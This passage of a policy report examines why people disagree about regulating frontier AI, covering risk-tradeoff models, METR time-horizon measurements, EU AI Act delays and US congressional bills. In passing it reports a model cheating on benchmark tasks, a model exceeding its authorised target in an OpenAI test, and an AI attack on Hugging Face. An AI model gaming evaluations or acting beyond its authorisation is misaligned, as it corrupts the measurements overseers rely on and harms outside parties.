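| How regulators learn | Can society undo adoption? | Chance of harm 25% | Chance of harm 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
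| They learn nothing | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 78% | 46% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

Two regulators who both put the chance of harm at 35% could therefore choose no adoption, full adoption or something in between. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are closest to the last row, where the regulator can learn by waiting, at no risk. In Gans's model, a regulator who waits learns nothing about harms that only use can reveal.

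Both assumptions are reasonable for some harms. Misinformation and disruption to schools fit Gans's model fairly well, because a government can observe them and respond. Learning from use doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody survives, but Gans was mainly concerned with more familiar harms. The Hugging Face attack falls in between, since it began as a laboratory test but damaged an outside company.

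Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They propose a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm, but under the cap society does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly with its more limited information. But the result does not protect against errors in the regulator's beliefs, and two regulators with different views of the danger would set different limits.

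### How much extinction risk is prosperity worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves learning aside and asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by g per cent a year and carries an h per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

v = g ÷ h,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

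How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption adds less well-being as consumption grows. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while with a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

Suppose g is 10, a growth rate Jones chose to be generous to AI, and h is 1, a level of risk he calls "completely made up". People should then use AI until v reaches 10. With a coefficient of 1, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g ÷ h is only 5, and people should not start using AI because that is below today's v.

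Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble. AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
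| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth would not justify a large gamble when the coefficient is 2. On the model's scale, an average American's well-being is now 6 and could never exceed 7, no matter how rich she became. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, so the largest acceptable risk is about 7%.

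Longer life has a much larger effect than greater wealth on how much risk is worth accepting, because it does not lose value in the same way. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably accept a risk several times larger than someone who expects it only to make people richer, even if they agree on the danger and are equally cautious.

Jones's gamble leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a pause for safety work to the model. After a later correction to the code, the results showed that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

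In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. In his main case, the chance of extinction over a decade is 1% and money could eliminate at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. With the same 1% risk, the best amount drops to 5.9% if money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and to zero if it could eliminate only a tenth.

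### Irreversible mistakes on both sides

Because of option value, the value of keeping a choice open, delaying a model's release can be better than releasing it now, even when releasing it now is better than never releasing it. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 5 if it is safe and do permanent damage worth 50 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25, compared with zero for never releasing it. If a year of testing would show whether the model is safe but reduce the benefits by a tenth, waiting and then releasing the model only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.95 × 4.5, or about 4.3, so the company should wait.

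The same reasoning can favour waiting before passing a law. For example, a permanent restriction might cause a loss of 5 if AI is safe and prevent a loss of 50 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 20%, passing the law now is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6. Waiting for conclusive evidence and passing the law only if AI proved dangerous would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, provided the evidence came before the catastrophe. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of the catastrophe coming first, if AI is dangerous, is below 40%.

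Two people who both argue for keeping options open may disagree about which mistake they could correct later. A law with an expiry date is easier for both to accept, because a bad law would be less permanent.

Keeping an option open also takes preparation. A government with no inspectors and no way to track AI chips cannot suddenly restrict AI when the evidence arrives. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make this case to anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible.

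### Whose future counts?

A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from existing, and people disagree about how much that matters. Suppose that counting those generations raises L from 100 years of output to a million. With p at 5%, the delay in the first example would then be worthwhile if it removed just over a millionth of the risk. Its cost would hardly matter, and the decision would depend almost entirely on whether r was positive or negative. Two people who both cared deeply about the distant future could therefore still disagree bitterly about the delay.

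Economists usually discount the future, which means giving later benefits less weight. At 1% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 37% of its full value, and at 3% it counts for about 5%. In Jones's model, a lower discount rate favours caution if AI only makes people richer. With a risk aversion of 2, lowering the rate reduces the largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, lowering the rate raises the figure from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

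Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the value of all future generations. Doing so would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now. Jones also gives future generations no weight in his 15.8% figure, which rises to 29.5% if he counts one future generation as large as the present one.

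Counting only people already alive can also support haste. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. He supposes that people have 40 more years to live on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. His more detailed models allow for safety progress, and many favour a delay of months or a few years.

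Bostrom's argument greatly increases the estimated harm from a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, a one-year delay would reduce deaths among people alive today only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. At an agreed p of 5%, r would have to be at least 15%, compared with 1% in the first example. This comparison makes the strong assumption that the cures would arrive almost at once.

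People would also bear these burdens unequally. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young people with comfortable lives. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral perspective and would not endorse it all things considered.

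### Is expected value a fit guide when nobody knows the probabilities?

Neither p nor r comes from counting past AI catastrophes, so both are uncertain, but a person can still use the formula by averaging over the possibilities. The man who put r at 0.5% might give a 6% chance to the woman's estimate of 10%. His average would then be about 1.07%, just above the break-even point, and he should support the delay. To keep opposing it, he would need to be about 95% sure that she is wrong.

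But he might also think there is a 6% chance that the delay would increase the risk by a tenth. His average then falls to 0.44%, and he should again oppose the delay. He can't find out by experiment whether that probability is 6% or 1%, yet his decision depends on it. This is a good reason to distrust a recommendation that depends on small probabilities someone has made up.

An expected-value calculation can still show how wrong its assumptions would have to be to change its conclusion. Jones ran his spending model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. These results are more informative than a single estimate, but they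 depend on the ranges Jones chose. He let the risk vary from 0% to 2%, a range that many of the worried researchers would consider far too low.

People can also choose a policy that works acceptably under every assumption they cannot rule out. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a government that wants to keep the monthly risk to about 1% and delay development by no more than a year. In his scenario, no policy can do both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as his central estimate. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, one policy can meet both limits and reduce the total risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

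This approach avoids assigning a probability to each level of productivity, but someone still has to decide which levels are too low to consider. A person who thinks safety research might achieve almost nothing cannot accept Gan's guarantee. She would have to allow a longer delay, tolerate more risk or give up on building the most advanced systems, and her choice would again depend on what she most feared losing.

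## How does the speed of AI progress affect agreement?

After a government decides how much risk to accept, it still has to pass a law, and AI may change a great deal before the law takes effect. Scholars call this delay regulatory lag, or the pacing problem. The journalist Alan Rusbridger argues in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* that the technology is developing too fast for its builders to understand, let alone lawmakers. If so, speed may also help explain why people still disagree, since AI keeps changing while they argue about it.

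### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the basic problem in his 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can still restrict it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

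The dilemma resembles the evidence dilemma, but it applies even when nobody fears a catastrophe. A city can restrict cars fairly easily while few people own one. Once it has built suburbs that people can reach only by car, the same restriction would cut residents off from their jobs.

Faster progress can leave lawmakers less time to act after they learn about a harm and before it becomes hard to prevent. Suppose a technology's harms take two years to become clear and the economy takes ten years to become dependent on it. Lawmakers then have eight years to act. If the economy becomes dependent in four years, they have only two, and a law that takes three years to pass will come too late.

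Collingridge's remedies for this problem included keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. Genus and Stirling add that many small production units leave a society with more options than a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that standard because a handful of companies train it in enormous data centres.

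### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure of speed is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, yet it failed every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length.

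The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher. In early 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

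The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

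Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met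 the standard the group expects of an employee.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

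People draw very different conclusions from such numbers. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares METR's chart to a Rorschach test, because enthusiasts use it to argue that human-level AI is close, while worried people use it to argue that disaster is near. The chart doesn't measure the chance of an AI takeover or how many jobs AI could do.

### The calendar of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has taken far longer. The dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

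| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models take effect |
| May 2026 | The Council and the Parliament postpone the rules for high-risk systems |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose rules take effect |
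| December 2027 | Most of the high-risk rules take effect |
| August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products take effect |

The Commission wrote its proposal to deal with uses such as facial recognition, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) summarizes New York Times reporting on this history. The Council and the Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Even the final law largely exempts research and testing before release, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

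The postponement delayed most of the high-risk rules by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold in that time. The models inside programs that screen job applicants, for example, may be very different by the time the rules apply, though that growth doesn't make the programs 22 times more dangerous.

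One official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, and it points companies to a code of practice instead. Some of the lag therefore came after the EU had agreed on a law.

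### How speed could keep people divided

One way fast AI progress could prolong disagreement is by making research out of date before people finish arguing about it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. A lawmaker who had used the survey as a reason to wait would have been relying on a forecast that looked badly out of date within two years.

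The same researchers' estimates can support opposite positions, depending on when they were made. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months later, they and several colleagues estimated that one part of that progress, AI's acceleration of AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario.

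People also argue from experience of different models. OpenAI built a test, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Someone who judges AI agents by the July attack could therefore think the problem is urgent, while someone who judges them by Astra's result could think OpenAI has fixed it. (OpenAI designed this test with a known failure in mind, so Astra's result says less about failures nobody has seen yet.)

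Company staff may also know things that outsiders can't check. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

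Rapid AI progress makes it harder to build a coalition, because each new model or incident can change what some politicians want before enough of them agree. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI and simplify others. By September, according to Parekh, members of the Commission were asking whether Europe needed tougher rules, and had reached no conclusion.

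### Disagreement about future speed

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve differ even more than accounts of how fast it is improving now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that people strongly disagree about whether the growth of time horizons will speed up, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The table starts with a time horizon of one working week, which takes 3.6 months to double the first time.

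| Time each later doubling takes | Task length after one year | Task length after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% longer than the one before | 8 weeks | 3 years |
| The same | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| 10% less than the one before | 14 weeks | No limit |

After one year, the forecasts are close enough for measurement error to hide the difference, but after three years they are far apart. The last row has no limit because each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 36 months. That is a reason both to worry and to distrust the formula. METR (2026) warns against reading too much into horizons of months or years, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months need collaboration.

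In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of this report. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems it would prefer as researchers to the best humans working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They want the whole industry to pause or substantially slow development.

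Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but he is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Better AI provides more research labour, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research down. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than the figure OpenAI reported from its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. His comparison is a good reason not to expect AI to do a year-long project on the basis of a trend line alone. It does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, since AI could still speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks.

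### Is speed really the cause?

People have sometimes regulated a new technology quickly. Scientists reported a practical way to transfer genes between organisms in 1973. The next year, leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded. Gene transfer was easier to regulate than AI because the agency paid for much of the work and there was hardly any industry to object. But governments can also regulate AI quickly. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

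People also disagree about slow-moving risks. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992. Decades of study have allowed scientists to settle many of the factual questions, but governments still argue about who should cut emissions, how fast, and how to divide the costs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the related point that Collingridge's dilemma, the tension between knowing enough and being able to act, is worse for some risks than for others.

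Rusbridger's own examples also weaken the case that speed is the main problem. At a hearing in 2018, a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free product. The company was 14 years old and openly sold advertising. Rusbridger notes that legislators are still working out how, or whether, to regulate social media. Their difficulty with a two-decade-old technology suggests a lack of expertise or will as much as a lack of time.

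Fast progress can help to resolve disagreements, because forecasts can be checked sooner. A forecast about the climate in 2100 can't be fully checked until then. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September of that year, and Todd says he had already corrected the errors behind his early forecasts by the end of 2025.

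Lag may also be a political choice. The amendment that postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules also added bans on uses such as making non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about six months after the amendment passed. EU institutions therefore acted fairly quickly on a harm that almost everyone condemns, while delaying rules that many businesses opposed. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, wrote in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing political debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave Brussels more time.

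Choice doesn't explain all of the lag, because some of the work, such as the missing standards, was simply late. But the contrast with the bans suggests that disagreement causes some of the lag, as well as resulting from it. If so, even a faster legislature would be slow on the questions its members disagree about most.

### Could rules adjust automatically?

Bengio and colleagues proposed requirements that tighten when AI reaches set milestones, so that people with different forecasts could accept the same law. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that AI will ever reach a milestone should expect to bear only a twentieth of the cost of complying with the rule. Someone more worried, who puts the chance at 80%, should expect the protection to arrive when she thinks it will matter. Such a law would also spare legislators from negotiating again after every advance.

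Governments, companies and researchers would still have to agree on how to measure a model's time horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 or 71 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. If a law required a licence for any model above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under the first estimate and covered under the second, so its developer would have had an obvious interest in how METR scored the cheating.

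Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and people already disagree about whether the company has reached it. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's report shows it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values above and below the twofold threshold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold may also depend on whether AI must explain the whole doubling or only most of it.

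A milestone also covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. A rule based on programming ability would do nothing about a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it. And lawmakers can change an automatic rule before it takes effect. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply automatically on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them about two months beforehand.

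## Why are legislatures and regulators slow to act?

The European Union has delayed its AI law, but the United States Congress has passed nothing that regulates how companies develop frontier models. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, reports more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law. Committees approved 11 more in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

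Congressional leaders were resisting quick action in the same week that several company heads were asking for oversight. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could police themselves and feared that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote. Some of this resistance was plain opposition, but some may have been institutional inertia, the tendency of institutions to keep existing rules even when many of their members want new ones.

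### Veto points

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where one person or body can stop a proposal. An ordinary federal bill usually needs a committee's approval in each chamber, a place on the House schedule, 60 of the 100 senators' votes to end debate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) that existing law is hard to change when several people or groups can block a new policy, because all of them must prefer it to the current one. Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10, and current law is at 2. The House majority wants 7, the senator who casts the sixtieth vote wants 4, and the president wants 3. Each supports a bill only if it is closer to what they want than current law is. The president will accept only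 bills between 2 and 4, so the House can get a law just short of 4 at most. If the president wanted 2 instead, the House couldn't change the law unless both chambers overrode his veto.

A member who wants 7 must then decide whether to settle for 4. She should probably accept if Congress will return to the subject soon, but the veto points that kept the law weak will also make it hard to strengthen. Congress passed its main law on children's online privacy in 1998. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the parties still disagreed about an update in late 2025, partly over enforcement and state law. People who expect only one AI law in a generation have good reason to hold out for everything they want, so slow lawmaking can prolong the disagreement.

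### Whose job is it?

Each congressional committee oversees particular departments, so the choice of regulator affects which members will have influence over it later. In 2026 the main proposals named four regulators. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, chose the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

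The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start mandatory testing within 90 days of becoming law and fine violators at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Almost a year later, Hawley was still recommending the bill as a possible approach.

The choice of department is a dispute about policy as well as jurisdiction. Trahan told an audience in September that Commerce would do the work "out in the open", not inside the national security apparatus. Someone who sees AI mainly as a weapons problem could reasonably prefer the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. But each additional department under consideration gives another group of members its own bill to defend. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee,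 was not part of the negotiations over a bill that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was helping to write.

### Regulatory debt

While Congress argues, officials use the laws they already have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which are usually meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

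In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when a government stretches old laws, meant for other industries, to cover a new technology. They adapt the term from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham described shortcuts in code as a debt, because they get a product out on time but make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart also count Congress's failure to properly regulate the markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, data brokerage and app stores.

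Existing laws can make new ones harder to pass, because opponents can say that the government already has enough power. Trump wrote in September that it had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Some reforms also look easier than they are because the institutions they copy depend on existing laws. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation enforces securities laws written by Congress and is supervised by a federal agency, but an AI version would have no comparable laws or agency to support it.

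Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection together. This would address more of the underlying problem, but it would probably take longer because a bill that covers three subjects needs agreement on all three. Congress has tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that a narrower law for frontier companies may be necessary now.

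### The testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

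Kornbluh, who wants much stricter regulation, puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year and contrasts it with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The contrast is a little unfair, since there are thousands of drugs and only about five frontier developers, but $10 million is not much even for five companies. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people, or six or seven per company, with nothing left for computers.

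Companies currently submit their models for testing voluntarily. If a law made release depend on the tests, a shortage of testers would either delay releases or lead officials to approve models after cursory checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would be effective only if the government testing centre could keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are so few companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that does not yet exist.

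Congress is short of expertise too. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Members need technical knowledge more now, because the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. That makes a regulator's actions easier to challenge in court when the statute is vague. Adam Schiff has spent four years learning about AI from companies and researchers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that he wasn't sure all his colleagues had done the same.

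### Why inaction costs politicians less

Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. When a safety law delays a useful product, the company and its customers know to blame the legislators, but nobody may ever find out if the law prevents an attack.

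A serious incident makes inaction riskier for politicians. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Requests from the companies themselves should also make it safer for politicians to act, and Schiff welcomed them. But Johnson concluded that companies that want to slow down can do so without a law.

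### Should federal law override state law?

Congress was divided over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, before any of the current bills existed. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version in a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its preemption covered only state laws specifically about developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

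Supporters of preemption point out that a company normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect regulate everyone. Londono calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent auditors.

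Even people who liked the rest of the June draft opposed its preemption provision. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but told reporters that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

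If Congress permanently blocked state laws and passed a weak federal one, supporters of the weak law could use veto points to stop Congress from changing it. With the three-year limit, Congress would have to pass another law to keep blocking state laws after the limit expired, and opponents could use the same veto points to stop that law.

### Three bills in December

Congress can draft quickly when a few members want to. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn the core of their 269-page draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version still aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, though the two are still talking.

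By early December, the revised FRONTIER Act had two serious competitors. Each of the three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
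| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The proposal in the last row would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, also wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

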